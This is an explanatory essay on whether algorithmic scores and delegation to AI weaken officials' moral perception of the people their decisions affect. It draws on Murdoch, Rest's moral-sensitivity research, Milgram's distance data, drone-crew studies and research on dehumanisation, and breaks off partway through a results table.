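# Algorithmic decision-making and the moral perception of affected people

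## What moral perception is and how its erosion could be measured

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to score, rank, recommend or decide when something is at stake for a person, such as a welfare payment, bail, a diagnosis or, in war, their life. Much of the public debate is about whether these systems are accurate and fair. A separate worry is that officials who use a score to decide about someone, or leave the decision to a machine, may lose some of their moral perception, which is the capacity to notice that a person's interests are at stake in a situation and that this matters to what one should do.

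In an invented but ordinary case, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim. Before she can read the file, the screen shows a fraud score of 82 out of 100 in red. The claimant twice reported his income late. She can suspend his payment, ask him for documents or let the claim run. He and the two children who live on the same money are the affected people, meaning those whom a decision is about or who bear its consequences. (Data protection law uses a different term, "data subjects", for people whose data an organisation processes.) The score is a form of decision support, in which an algorithm scores, ranks, recommends or narrows the options while a human formally decides. If the office let the software suspend payments by itself, that would be delegation, which means handing the choice or its execution to a machine or another person.

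Several things could go wrong when the caseworker acts on the man's score. She never meets him, and many writers argue that such separation, whether physical or procedural, weakens concern; they call it moral distance. She may see him mainly as an item to clear (objectification) or credit him with less feeling or thought than she would a neighbour (dehumanisation). She may feel less responsible for the outcome because the software and her manager also had a part in it (diffusion of responsibility). Clicking "confirm" may hardly feel like doing something to someone, in which case she has a weaker sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an outcome through her own action. She may give the 82 more weight than its reliability warrants (automation bias). After some years she may have lost the skill of judging such cases, or a newer colleague may never have acquired it, which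 critics call moral deskilling. Her employer, meanwhile, may point to her as the human oversight, the person who monitors, corrects or overrides the automated system.

None of this is the same as failing to notice the man, because she can feel barely responsible and still see clearly that he is about to miss his rent.

### Seeing before judging

The idea that morality starts with seeing owes much to the British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999). Her Oxford contemporaries mostly studied choices and the principles behind them, but Murdoch thought morality began earlier, with how a person sees a situation. "I can only choose within the world I can see," she wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, an entry by the philosopher Lawrence Blum, explains that, on this view, someone who does not register another person's distress will not even try to attend to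 them.

Murdoch called the effort that moral perception takes "attention", a "just and loving gaze" at a particular individual. Her best-known example is a mother-in-law, M, who finds her son's wife, D, vulgar and juvenile but behaves impeccably towards her. D then moves away or dies, so M can no longer do anything that affects her. M comes to suspect that she has been jealous and snobbish, looks again at the D she remembers, and finds her spontaneous and youthful instead. Murdoch holds that M has done moral work, even though her outward behaviour has not changed. This makes moral perception hard to measure, since M's conduct was correct throughout. A caseworker might likewise follow every rule whether or not she sees her claimants clearly.

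Attention also differs from information. Someone can learn that a person likes chocolate or fears snakes without attending to that person, and Julius King, one of Murdoch's fictional characters, reads people acutely in order to hurt them. Moral perception therefore does not automatically improve when a file contains more information about someone, or decline when it contains less.

Murdoch located the main obstacles inside the self, in fantasy and self-absorption. Blum objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that she almost ignored the social ones. People absorb stereotypes about race, class or neighbourhood without choosing them, and these affect how they see strangers far more than private fantasies do. Murdoch wrote mostly about people one knows, while a caseworker deals with strangers all day, so Blum's amendment is probably more useful for the benefits office than Murdoch's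 original account. Like a stereotype, a red 82 is ready-made and carries an evaluation, and the caseworker sees it before she sees the man. Whether it also affects how she sees him, as a stereotype would, is an empirical question.

Blum argued in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that moral perception comes before principles and deliberation. An agent may hold good principles, test them impartially and deliberate well, but none of this may help if she does not perceive the situation as a moral one or misperceives what is at stake in it. On this view, one of the large moral differences between people is in what they fail to notice.

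Some philosophers doubt that anyone literally perceives wrongness the way they perceive yellow. *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022) separates the claim that moral properties are part of the content of perception from a more modest claim about attention. It recommends the modest claim to those who think of virtue as a sensitivity to what matters in a situation, arguing that it has strong empirical support. Critics reply that most of this support concerns thinking rather than perceiving, and that what drives attention still needs explaining. The dispute can stay open here, because what matters to the claimant is whether the caseworker attends to his circumstances and what might draw that attention elsewhere.

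In *Moral Perception and Responsiveness*, the philosopher Peggy DesAutels (2012) argues that people frame situations in real time and cannot always consciously direct what they perceive. She also denies that a list of explicit rules about what is salient could solve the problem. If she is right, the order in which a screen shows the score and the file could matter, because an instruction to disregard the score comes too late for someone who has already read it. An office could test this by showing half its staff the score first and the other half the file first.

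### A chain of four steps

Psychologists developed a similar concept separately. James Rest divided moral action into moral sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. He defined moral sensitivity as a person's awareness of how their actions affect others and of the different responses open to them. For decades researchers mostly studied judgment, or how people work out which action is right. But *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007), a review of attempts to measure sensitivity, reports that judgment accounts for only about 10–15% of the variance in moral behaviour. Studying how well people reason about dilemmas therefore leaves most of their conduct unexplained, though sensitivity does not necessarily account for the rest.

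Jordan found three definitions of sensitivity in use: recognising a moral issue, recognising it and reacting with feeling, and recognising it and treating it as important. Moral perception as defined above is closest to the last. It involves both noticing a fact and giving it weight, and the caseworker may notice that the man has children without giving that any weight.

Adapted to decisions that people share with machines, these accounts yield a chain:

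1. **Noticing:** the decider registers that there is a person whose interests are at stake.
2. **Weighing:** she gives those interests some weight.
3. **Owning:** she takes the decision as hers.
4. **Acting:** she does what this requires, which may mean overriding the score or picking up the phone.

Moral perception consists of noticing and weighing. Owning is a separate step, although Rest does not name it as a component, because a machine in the process disturbs it so easily. Judgment is not a separate step because a caseworker who sees the man, cares what happens to him, and then reaches the wrong verdict has not failed in moral perception.

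The chain is a logical order, but its steps need not occur in that order. Rest and his colleagues wrote that their components do not follow a set sequence and feed back into one another. Someone who stops regarding decisions as hers may, after a while, stop looking closely at the people they affect. Weakened responsibility could plausibly erode moral perception in this way, but evidence that people feel less responsible would not by itself show that they notice less.

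### How much the human hands over

"Using AI" covers very different arrangements. With plain advice, the caseworker reads the file and the software offers a score. With narrowed options, the software shows her only the thirty claims it ranks as most suspicious. With goal-setting, she tells the system to cut overpayments by 5% and lets it decide how. With a full handover, the system stops payments without anyone reviewing the cases. Each arrangement threatens a different part of the chain. Narrowed options can remove people from view before any human can notice them, while under goal-setting a human still sets the policy but may never learn whom it affected.

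The official label does not reliably show which arrangement is in force. *From Delegation to Moral Abdication* (Mühlhoff, 2026) classifies uses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by how much judgment the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps, including control over the knowledge on which the decision rests. Two uses can look alike on screen but differ greatly on these dimensions. In one of the paper's case studies, contract termination in public administration, the interface and the institution's framing can hide how much judgment the official has given away. Mühlhoff argues that use remains defensible as tool use as long as people keep control of the knowledge base, judge independently, and can justify the decision and answer for it. Where those conditions fail, delegation threatens to become what he calls moral abdication.

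*The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes consulting a system, deferring to it and delegating to it, and warns that researchers must establish where delegation occurs rather than assume it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, turns these distinctions into coding rules. One sign of moderate delegation is that a user asks what to do, typically three or more times in a conversation, and gets specific actions back instead of help thinking the choice through. Many such choices concern the user's own life, so the criterion is better at detecting when users give up authorship of their decisions than when they lose sight of other people. It would still transfer easily to an office, where researchers could check whether a caseworker asks the system what the late reports might mean or whether to suspend.

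Behavioural research on dishonesty instead classifies machines by the social role they play. A role model sets an example that people copy, an advisor recommends a course of action, a partner acts jointly with a person for shared gain, and a delegate does what the person would rather not do directly. Role models and advisors can change what someone thinks is acceptable. Partners and delegates are more insidious because they let a person profit from a wrong without changing her moral views. The software that produces the caseworker's score is an advisor, but it becomes a delegate when instructed to meet a savings target.

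### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that algorithms dull moral perception may mean any of three things. The first is that a caseworker attends less to a claimant while a score is on the screen, but not afterwards. The second is that years of such work change her, so that she would overlook claimants even without a score. The third is that the office now treats claimants differently, for example because it has abolished interviews.

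A half-hour experiment can establish only the passing effect. To detect a lasting change in individuals, researchers have to follow the same people over months or years, ideally alongside colleagues who never had the software. Institutional change can be measured from records, such as how many claimants get a hearing and how long a wrongly suspended payment takes to resume. It can also happen while everyone's moral perception stays intact. If management drops the interviews, a caseworker may be as perceptive as ever but no longer meet the claimants.

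A case from Ford in the 1970s shows how easily one might blame erosion on the wrong cause. The company's Pinto could burst into flames when another car struck it from behind at more than 30 miles per hour. A recall coordinator reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which people had died, and voted against a recall. According to Jordan, the coordinator later wrote that concern for people's lives had woken him at night when he was new to the job, and that over time it became "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". This is one man's recollection, but it clearly describes lasting erosion, and no algorithm was involved. If Ford had introduced risk-scoring software in his second year, the software would have been an obvious thing to blame for the change.

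### What the usual measures reach

Experiments on algorithms and morality tend to record one of five things. The table compares these with the chain, and its last row adds a sixth method from Rest's tradition.

| Measure | What participants do | Step it reaches | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated responsibility | Rate how responsible they feel | Owning | Whether they noticed or cared about anyone |
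| Time-interval estimates | Judge the gap between their own key press and its outcome | Owning, as felt control | Whether another person mattered to them at all |
| Money given | Split a sum with a stranger, or let a machine do it | Acting | Why they gave little |
| Options chosen | Approve, refuse, override | Acting | Whether they followed advice blindly or because it was good |
| Ratings of humanness | Rate how much someone can feel or think | Weighing, indirectly | Whether the rating guides any decision |
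| Listing what matters in a case | Describe the issues and people involved | Noticing, partly weighing | Whether they would notice unprompted at work |

The time-interval method relies on people's tendency to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted voluntarily. Researchers interpret a longer estimate as a weaker sense of agency, though some psychologists think the estimates reflect perceived causation instead. Under either interpretation, a participant can produce the effect alone in a room by pressing a key and hearing a tone.

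How people divide money is harder to interpret as a measure of moral perception than it looks. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient, to study whether people use an AI agent to offload responsibility for a morally sensitive choice. Someone who delegates for that reason has presumably noticed the recipient and felt that he has a claim, since otherwise she would have no responsibility to offload. Her delegation reflects badly on her conduct, but if anything it is evidence that her moral perception was working.

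Methods for measuring whether people notice moral issues have existed for decades. In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, dental students observe a professional interaction, take the dentist's role and say what they would recommend and why. Raters then score whether the students noticed, for instance, how little the patient understood about his own condition. Jordan reports close agreement between raters (correlation .87) and reasonable stability of scores over two weeks (.69). Scores correlated with a standard test of moral judgment among first-year students (.51) but not significantly among older ones (.24), which suggests that the two tests measure different abilities. In another study, viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and discussed it in open interviews. On average, they mentioned 1.74 of the 6 parties with a stake in how the media had reported it.

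A count like this is almost what is needed to test the claim about algorithms. Researchers could give caseworkers the same file with and without a score, ask them to describe the case, and count how often they mention the children. The method has two weaknesses: experts often decide in advance which issues exist, and asking people to study a case makes them more attentive than they would be on a busy morning. The results can also be unexpected. In a study of business intelligence professionals that Jordan reviews, the researchers expected a competitive setting to reduce moral awareness, but it increased. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a fraud score narrows attention.

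Sensitivity also appears to be learnable. Narvaez (2017), who builds teaching materials on Rest's model, treats the model's components as skills in which novices can become experts. On this view, experts in sensitivity read a situation quickly and accurately. If sensitivity grows with practice, it might fade without it, though the teaching evidence does not establish that it does.

### Compared with whom?

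A measure of erosion needs a baseline, which should be real caseworkers, with their heavy workloads, bad days and prejudices. Any software would look like a loss compared with a wise official who has unlimited time and meets every claimant face to face.

People systematically misjudge the human baseline. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) describes a representative German sample who thought human experts were wrong in 20–30% of their predictions about loan default or reoffending, which is probably an underestimate, and who wanted machines to be wrong in less than 10%. Similarly, patients prefer human doctors because they expect AI to miss what is particular about them, but they don't consider how well doctors notice it. The paper also cites growing evidence that the groups who feel most at risk of biased human decisions may be the least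 averse to machine decisions, apparently because they already know what human decisions are like.

The fair comparison therefore keeps the caseworker, workload and file the same and removes only the score. A second comparison group would help, in which a colleague writes "looks dodgy to me" in a note on the file. If caseworkers overlook the children as much with the note as with the score of 82, the problem is seeing a verdict before reading the case, and removing the algorithm would not fix it.

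## Moral distance between decision-makers and affected people

A caseworker who uses decision software may decide a claim from a file without meeting the claimant, as officials did long before such software existed. Writers on moral distance hold that people find it harder to hurt someone they can see, hear or touch. If they are right, assessing an algorithm's effect requires establishing how much separation it adds to what was already there.

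### Milgram's near and distant victims

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to punish a "learner" for mistakes on a memory test with electric shocks that rose to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) used Milgram's handwritten data sheets to confirm how many participants in each version of the experiment continued to 450 volts.

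| Position of the learner | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Another room, audible cries | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, teacher holds his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Another room, someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

In Milgram's experiments, hearing the learner scream made almost no difference to obedience, but sitting in the same room with him cut it by more than a third. According to Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, the learner in the first row still pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped responding. The table also lists a pilot study without any sound, in which every participant continued to the end.

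Critics have badly damaged the credibility of Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram devised the versions ad hoc, with 20 or 40 people in each. Many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to get people to continue. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb objects that Milgram compared versions run at different times, so they may have differed in more than distance. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Grzyb and his colleagues therefore varied the layout within a single experiment, and found that people obey more when the authority is close by.

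The effect of the learner's closeness holds up against some of this criticism. Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 participants from 21 versions and found that people obeyed less when the learner was nearer, even after allowing for other differences between versions. People also obeyed less when they knew the learner (3 of 20 gave every shock to a friend or relative) and when they had to press the switch themselves, though this last result rests on a single version with 40 people. Pooling doesn't remove the possibility that some participants doubted the learner was being hurt. Participants could more easily dismiss a victim in the next room as a fake than one whose hand they were holding, and that alone could explain part of the pattern.

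Distance also did little by itself. When the experimenter let teachers choose the voltage, with the learner still out of sight, only 1 in 40 went to the maximum. Distance seems to make it easier to follow an instruction to hurt someone, but it doesn't seem to make people want to. Milgram recorded only what people did, so a teacher who went on to 450 volts may have been well aware of the learner's suffering.

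### Distance without machines

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman built on Milgram in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) recounts his argument that bureaucracy works like a "moral sleeping pill". An organisation splits a task into small steps, so each worker does something innocuous and the outcome happens elsewhere, to people he never sees. His superiors judge him by how well he performs his step, and in time theirs becomes the only judgment he cares about. The organisation measures its success in costs and throughput, using the same measures for people as for freight.

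The closest thing to an experiment on moral distance is the Milgram variation in which the participant read out the test questions while someone else gave the shocks. Nearly everyone continued to the end. Bauman thought technology increased moral distance because it lets people act effectively from ever farther away. But he was explaining the Holocaust, which officials helped to organise before offices had computers, so moral distance predates software.

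Procedure also protects people. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin acknowledge that distance can make decisions more impartial and limit favouritism. For example, a claimant whose accent irritates the caseworker may be better off if the caseworker never hears it.

### The interface as a buffer

The engineer Mary Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", a layer that lets people distance themselves from what they are doing. She distinguishes the buffer, which is an artefact or process, from the moral disengagement it makes easier in a person. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people suspend their self-censure in order to do something reprehensible.

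Cummings argues that the buffer has two parts. A screen hides signs of suffering that might have made someone hesitate, and users start to treat the computer as an agent that can take the blame. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. Cummings fears that a long run of accurate predictions would lead overworked staff to follow its output by default, and that they could then tell themselves the computer had switched off the life support. Another example is a missile-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could further detach planners from the deaths they were planning.

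These worries are plausible, but Cummings does not test whether anyone plans strikes differently without the dog. Her evidence for the effect of distance comes from Milgram and from the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported virtually no refusals to fire from long range. She incorrectly gives 70% as the refusal rate in Milgram's study when the learner was in sight. That was the rate when participants had to touch him, and it was 60% when he was only in the same room.

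### Drone crews: far away and watching

*Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) at first treats the crews of armed drones, who kill from thousands of miles away and then drive home, as a clear case of moral distance. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh starts from Aristotle's condition that people are fully responsible only if they know what they are doing, and adds Emmanuel Levinas's idea that a vulnerable face itself forbids killing. In what Coeckelbergh calls "screenfighting", the killer sees a dot or a target instead of a face and no longer fully knows what he is doing.

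Coeckelbergh revises this view later in the paper. Drone cameras let crews watch the same people for days or months, and one colonel told a reporter, "I see mothers with children, I see fathers with children". Coeckelbergh concludes that surveillance allows "empathic bridging", in which crews again see the people on the ground as individuals with faces and lives. He concedes that this does not generally stop crews from firing, and that press interviews are weak evidence for the claim.

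Better evidence has since appeared, and it is hard to reconcile with Grossman's claim about long range. Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who interviewed drone aircrew, describes how the pilot and the sensor operator both watch the target on video until the weapon lands. About 74% of the pilots reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the share hardly varied with their previous job or combat experience. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that Campo also found 22 cases in which crews had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation did not call for it or feared too much collateral damage.

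A University of Portsmouth video describes one such refusal. A crew had legal authority to kill a Taliban fighter who was laying a roadside bomb. He was dozens of miles from home in freezing weather with his young son, and the crew did not fire because they reasoned that the boy would probably die of exposure if they killed his father at nightfall. This was moral perception in the full sense, since the crew noticed the boy, weighed what would happen to him and acted on it. It depended on a camera good enough to show a child. Such cases show that moral perception is possible at a distance, but not how often it occurs.

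Researchers have mostly measured how many drone crew members suffer afterwards. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) found that 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) compares this with 10–18% among personnel returning from deployment. In *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022) found PTSD diagnoses in 3.26% of 2,856 drone operators and 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers. After they adjusted for age, combat history and other differences, the operators' risk was still 34% lower.

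Nelson and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar or lower rates of mental disorder among drone operators, or mixed results, depending on the comparison group. But a 2023 review found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews than among the crews of ordinary military aircraft, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026).

These rates don't measure concern for the people on the ground. Infantry soldiers fear for their own lives, which could explain their higher rates of PTSD regardless of how much they care about the enemy. Drone crews can also be distressed for reasons unrelated to killing. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) found high distress in 10.72% of operators, who mainly blamed staffing, shifts and long hours.

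*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) surveyed 715 Air Force drone personnel who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened. Of these, 6.15% met the criteria for PTSD. The odds rose with the number of times they had seen enemy forces kill bystanders or had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death.

Research on moral injury, meaning lasting guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal after events that violate a person's moral beliefs, suggests the same. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, analysed answers from about 375 people and found that moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved noncombatants or a feeling of responsibility. Nobody has yet established how common moral injury is among drone crews. The US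 defence policy bill for 2026 told the Pentagon to measure the prevalence of conditions including moral injury (DefenseScoop, 2025).

People can watch someone through a camera from another continent, feel responsible for him and suffer for it later. Second World War bomber crews flew only a few miles above their victims but saw smoke rather than people. The comparison suggests that seeing people matters more than physical distance, although no study of crews has varied the distance while keeping what they saw the same.

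Moral distance may depend on more than whether decision-makers can see the people they affect. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Close to me but unreachable* (2023), a transparent plexiglass barrier between participants and a screen reduced activity in brain areas involved in interaction with others. The barrier did not change participants' performance, so this is only weak evidence that people respond less to someone they can see but cannot reach. A drone pilot is in this position because he cannot speak to the man on his screen, whereas a caseworker can at least telephone the person affected.

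### Closeness without contact

When Milgram moved the learner closer, he also changed the teacher's task, because the teacher had to hold the learner's hand to a shock plate rather than just press a switch. In *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026) tried to separate the effect of distance from that of the physical act, using computer-based versions of the trolley dilemma, in which killing one person saves five from a runaway train.

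In one study, 261 participants could sacrifice a victim by pushing him, shooting him or pulling a lever that opened a trapdoor beneath him. They were less willing to do so when the act brought them closer to him. Guilt, shame and regret were also strongest at close range, and participants expected to feel worse about the option they had rejected than about the one they chose. This would be consistent with people choosing the option they expect to feel less bad about.

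Because the action and the distance changed together in that study, a second study gave 46 new participants the same lever every time and changed only how far away the victim appeared. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports that people still sacrificed him more readily when he appeared farther away. Alfeo and her colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, reporting that large differences in perceived distance affected choices and minor ones did not. With 46 people, a small effect would have been easy to miss. In an earlier experiment, however, Migliore, D'Aurizio and Curcio (2018), in *Moral Judgment and Empathic/Deontological Guilt*, found more willingness to sacrifice in scenarios that placed participants physically close to potential victims.

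All these choices were hypothetical, and even the expected result is a problem for the view that closeness is the same as moral perception. A participant who spares the man beside her lets five others die. Closeness has drawn her attention to him, perhaps at the expense of the others. In a benefits office, a claimant who comes to the counter may likewise do better than those whom staff know only from their files.

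### What the score adds

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin give the most complete list of the distances AI might create. Proximity distance can be physical, temporal or cultural. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, from complex processes in which nobody can say who is responsible, and from "principlism", which means following rules without regard to the particular case.

The main example is Amazon, which rated delivery drivers by algorithm and dismissed them by automatic email, including a mother who had earlier read in the app that she was doing a "great" job. A human manager might have driven the route herself and would have had to speak to the driver before dismissing her. University admissions illustrate cultural distance. Only one student in twenty gets the top grade in Spain, so a program that converts grades mechanically underrates Spanish applicants.

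One proposed remedy for moral distance is the ethics of care, a moral theory associated with Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, which starts from the needs and relationships of particular people instead of from impartial principles. Designers would ask who depends on the person being assessed, what circumstances lie behind the data, how vulnerable the person is and whether anyone has heard their side. An applicant's poor grades might then look different if she had been nursing a sick parent.

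A benefits office could act on this immediately, for instance by requiring a phone call before suspending anyone's benefits, but no one has tested whether that would change decisions. The ethics of care also suits a public office less well than a firm. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin draw partly on Burton and Dunn's principle that managers should protect the least advantaged from harm and otherwise privilege those with whom they have a close relationship, but a caseworker who did so would be guilty of favouritism.

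Villegas-Galaviz and Martin write that AI increases distance because it leaves no human in the loop. This fits Amazon's emails better than the benefits office, where the caseworker still decides. The fraud score leaves her as close to the claimant as she was before, unless management uses it as a reason to abolish interviews. It does add bureaucratic distance, because engineers chose the variables, perhaps years ago and from other people's cases, and a manager decided which scores should appear in red. These people are in the position of Milgram's participants who read out the questions while someone else pressed the switch. The caseworker is in the position of the person who pressed it, and would lose that position only if the office let the software suspend payments by itself. If Bauman was right about split tasks, engineers and managers are therefore the most likely to lose sight of the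 claimant, but experiments on users of decision support never test them.

A caseworker's moral distance from a claimant depends largely on whether the software hides his circumstances or shows her more of them, as a drone's camera shows its operator more of a distant person. How far away he lives probably matters less than whether she can see, next to his score of 82, that two children depend on the payment.

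## What happens when people are represented as scores

Software calculates a fraud score from records of events in a person's life. Suppose a man's employer twice paid him on the wrong day, so he twice reported his income late to the benefits office. The office stored only the dates of his reports. Its software starts every claimant at 30 points, adds 20 for each late report of income and adds 12 for a recent change of address. The man has just moved, so he scores 82. The number appears in red because it is above 75, the threshold a manager set. Real systems use more variables and estimate the points statistically from past cases, but people still have to decide which events to record, how to turn them into variables and where to set the threshold.

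Scoring people loses information at every stage. The form records the date of a report but not the reason it was late. Once the software has added up the points, someone who has reported late and someone who never has can both score 82. The threshold then separates scores that are nearly the same, making a 76 look alarming and a 74 look harmless.

Even a perfectly accurate fraud score measures only what is at stake for the office, which is the likelihood that a claimant is cheating. It leaves out what a suspension would do to him. One claimant may have savings while another with the same score has two children and rent due on Friday, and moral perception requires noticing that difference.

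Hiring software scores people in a similar way. *AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem* (Fritts and Cabrera, 2021) describes vendors who assess applicants with personality tests, puzzle games and video interviews. A firm may supply data on its past employees, which the software uses to predict an applicant's sales figures or performance reviews, sometimes by looking for traits such as "openness" or "warmness" in a short video. The resulting number represents the applicant's value to the firm.

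### Two forms of dehumanisation

Whether a score changes how a decision-maker sees someone is a psychological question, and "dehumanising" can mean different things. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms in *Dehumanization* (2006). One is seeing people as lacking the traits that separate humans from animals, such as self-control, refinement, moral sensibility and complex thought. The other is seeing them as lacking traits people consider typical of humans, whether or not other species share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own.

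In what Haslam calls animalistic dehumanisation, people deny others the first set of qualities and see them as coarse, childlike or driven by appetite. This is common in racist propaganda. In mechanistic dehumanisation, which overlaps with objectification, people deny others the second set and see them as cold, passive and interchangeable, like objects or automata.

Haslam and his colleagues had evidence that people distinguish these two ideas. In three studies, participants rated personality traits on both, and the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related. In a test of automatic associations, participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Mechanistic dehumanisation can therefore apply to groups that people do not despise, such as businesspeople.

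Animalistic dehumanisation comes with disgust and contempt, while the mechanistic form comes with indifference and can arise without conflict. If a fraud score affects how the caseworker sees the claimant, indifference is the more likely result. She would see him as the fourth claimant that morning with a score of 82, and would not wonder how he was feeling. Since she would feel no hostility towards him, she would have little reason to suspect that anything was wrong with how she saw him.

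Haslam cites many critics who accuse medicine, educational testing and computing of dehumanising people mechanistically, because their standard procedures neglect what is individual about a patient or student. He collected these complaints to build his model, and they are not evidence that a doctor who reads a lab value sees her patient as less human. His own research shows that mild mechanistic dehumanisation is common without any technology. Undergraduates attributed more of the typically human traits to themselves than to the average student. A caseworker probably attributes fewer of these traits to claimants than to herself, even before she sees their scores.

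### Do numbers numb concern?

People who worry that numbers dull concern often cite the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person in need than to many people described by statistics. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), people on a Pennsylvania campus earned $5 for a short survey and were then invited to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture, while others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. In the first study, with 121 people, donations averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the figures. When people were told about the effect before donating, the average for Rokia fell to $1.36 and donations in response to the figures barely changed.

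Another of their studies, with 159 participants, comes closer to a file with a score attached because a third group saw both Rokia and the figures.

| What donors saw | Average donation out of $5 |
|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.38 |
| Figures | $1.14 |
| Rokia and the figures | $1.43 |

Adding the figures cut donations for the same girl, Rokia, by 40%. In another study, people gave less for Rokia after solving arithmetic problems than after describing their feelings about words such as "baby". Small and colleagues concluded that calculation weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for large groups. If so, a caseworker who has to think about points and thresholds might feel less sympathy for the person she is assessing.

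Later studies have failed to reproduce the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and records it as a failure. They estimated that identifiability explained 0.0% of the variance in the outcome, with an upper limit of 0.3%, compared with about 6% in the first of the original studies. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review of research on giving, led by René Bekkers, which found that the effect also failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The registered report may be Maier's, in which case the two sources overlap. The review did find support for one related way to increase donations, which is to ask donors to think about helping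 one person before they decide how many to help.

The identifiable victim effect is thus weak support for the idea that a fraud score numbs concern. Even if the effect were solid, it would fit this case imperfectly, because the figures donors saw described millions of strangers, whereas the score of 82 describes the claimant himself. In the first study, donors also reported much the same feelings about Rokia as about the figures, although they gave her more than twice as much.

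An earlier experiment suggests that a number can be enough to make someone an individual. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested whether people care more about a victim whose identity is already settled, even if they learn nothing personal about him. Participants who had kept their money could give some to "victims" who had lost theirs and whom they knew only by a number. They gave more if the number had already been drawn than if the draw was still to come. In a field version, people donated more towards a house for a needy family when they read that the family "has been selected" rather than "will be selected". The benefits claimant's identity is also settled, since his file is open on the screen. If this finding is right, the score does not make him any less of a particular person, but the finding is in doubt because of what has happened to its better-known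 successor.

### Machines that seem human

There is more direct evidence that AI can make people see others as less human, but it concerns AI that seems to have feelings. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, drew on research into how thinking about one example of a category changes people's judgment of the whole category. If the example seems typical, people judge the category as more like it (assimilation). If it seems extreme, they use it as a standard of comparison and judge the category as less like it (contrast). Kim and McGill reasoned that a machine with apparent emotions seems close enough to human to count as an example of the human category. Because people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person does, it should lower their view of people, an effect Kim and McGill call "assimilation-induced dehumanization".

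In the first experiment, 195 participants watched the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were then somewhat more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and making them wear tracking wristbands (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale). They didn't report a greater desire for power or a lower opinion of humans in general. People can apparently treat others as less human without disliking them, as in Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanization.

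Two further experiments measured dehumanisation directly by asking participants to rate people in general on items such as whether they were "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The second experiment, with 451 participants, also varied whether the robot had ordinary abilities or extraordinary ones such as X-ray and infrared vision. The third, with 651 participants, used descriptions of medical software instead of robots.

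| What participants saw or read about | Dehumanisation of people in general (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Dancing robot, ordinary abilities | 3.32 |
| Parkour robot, ordinary abilities | 2.99 |
| Dancing robot, extraordinary vision | 2.83 |
| Parkour robot, extraordinary vision | 3.16 |
| Therapy program that responds to emotions | 3.12 |
| Program that diagnoses illness | 2.92 |
| Program that summarises survey answers | 2.86 |

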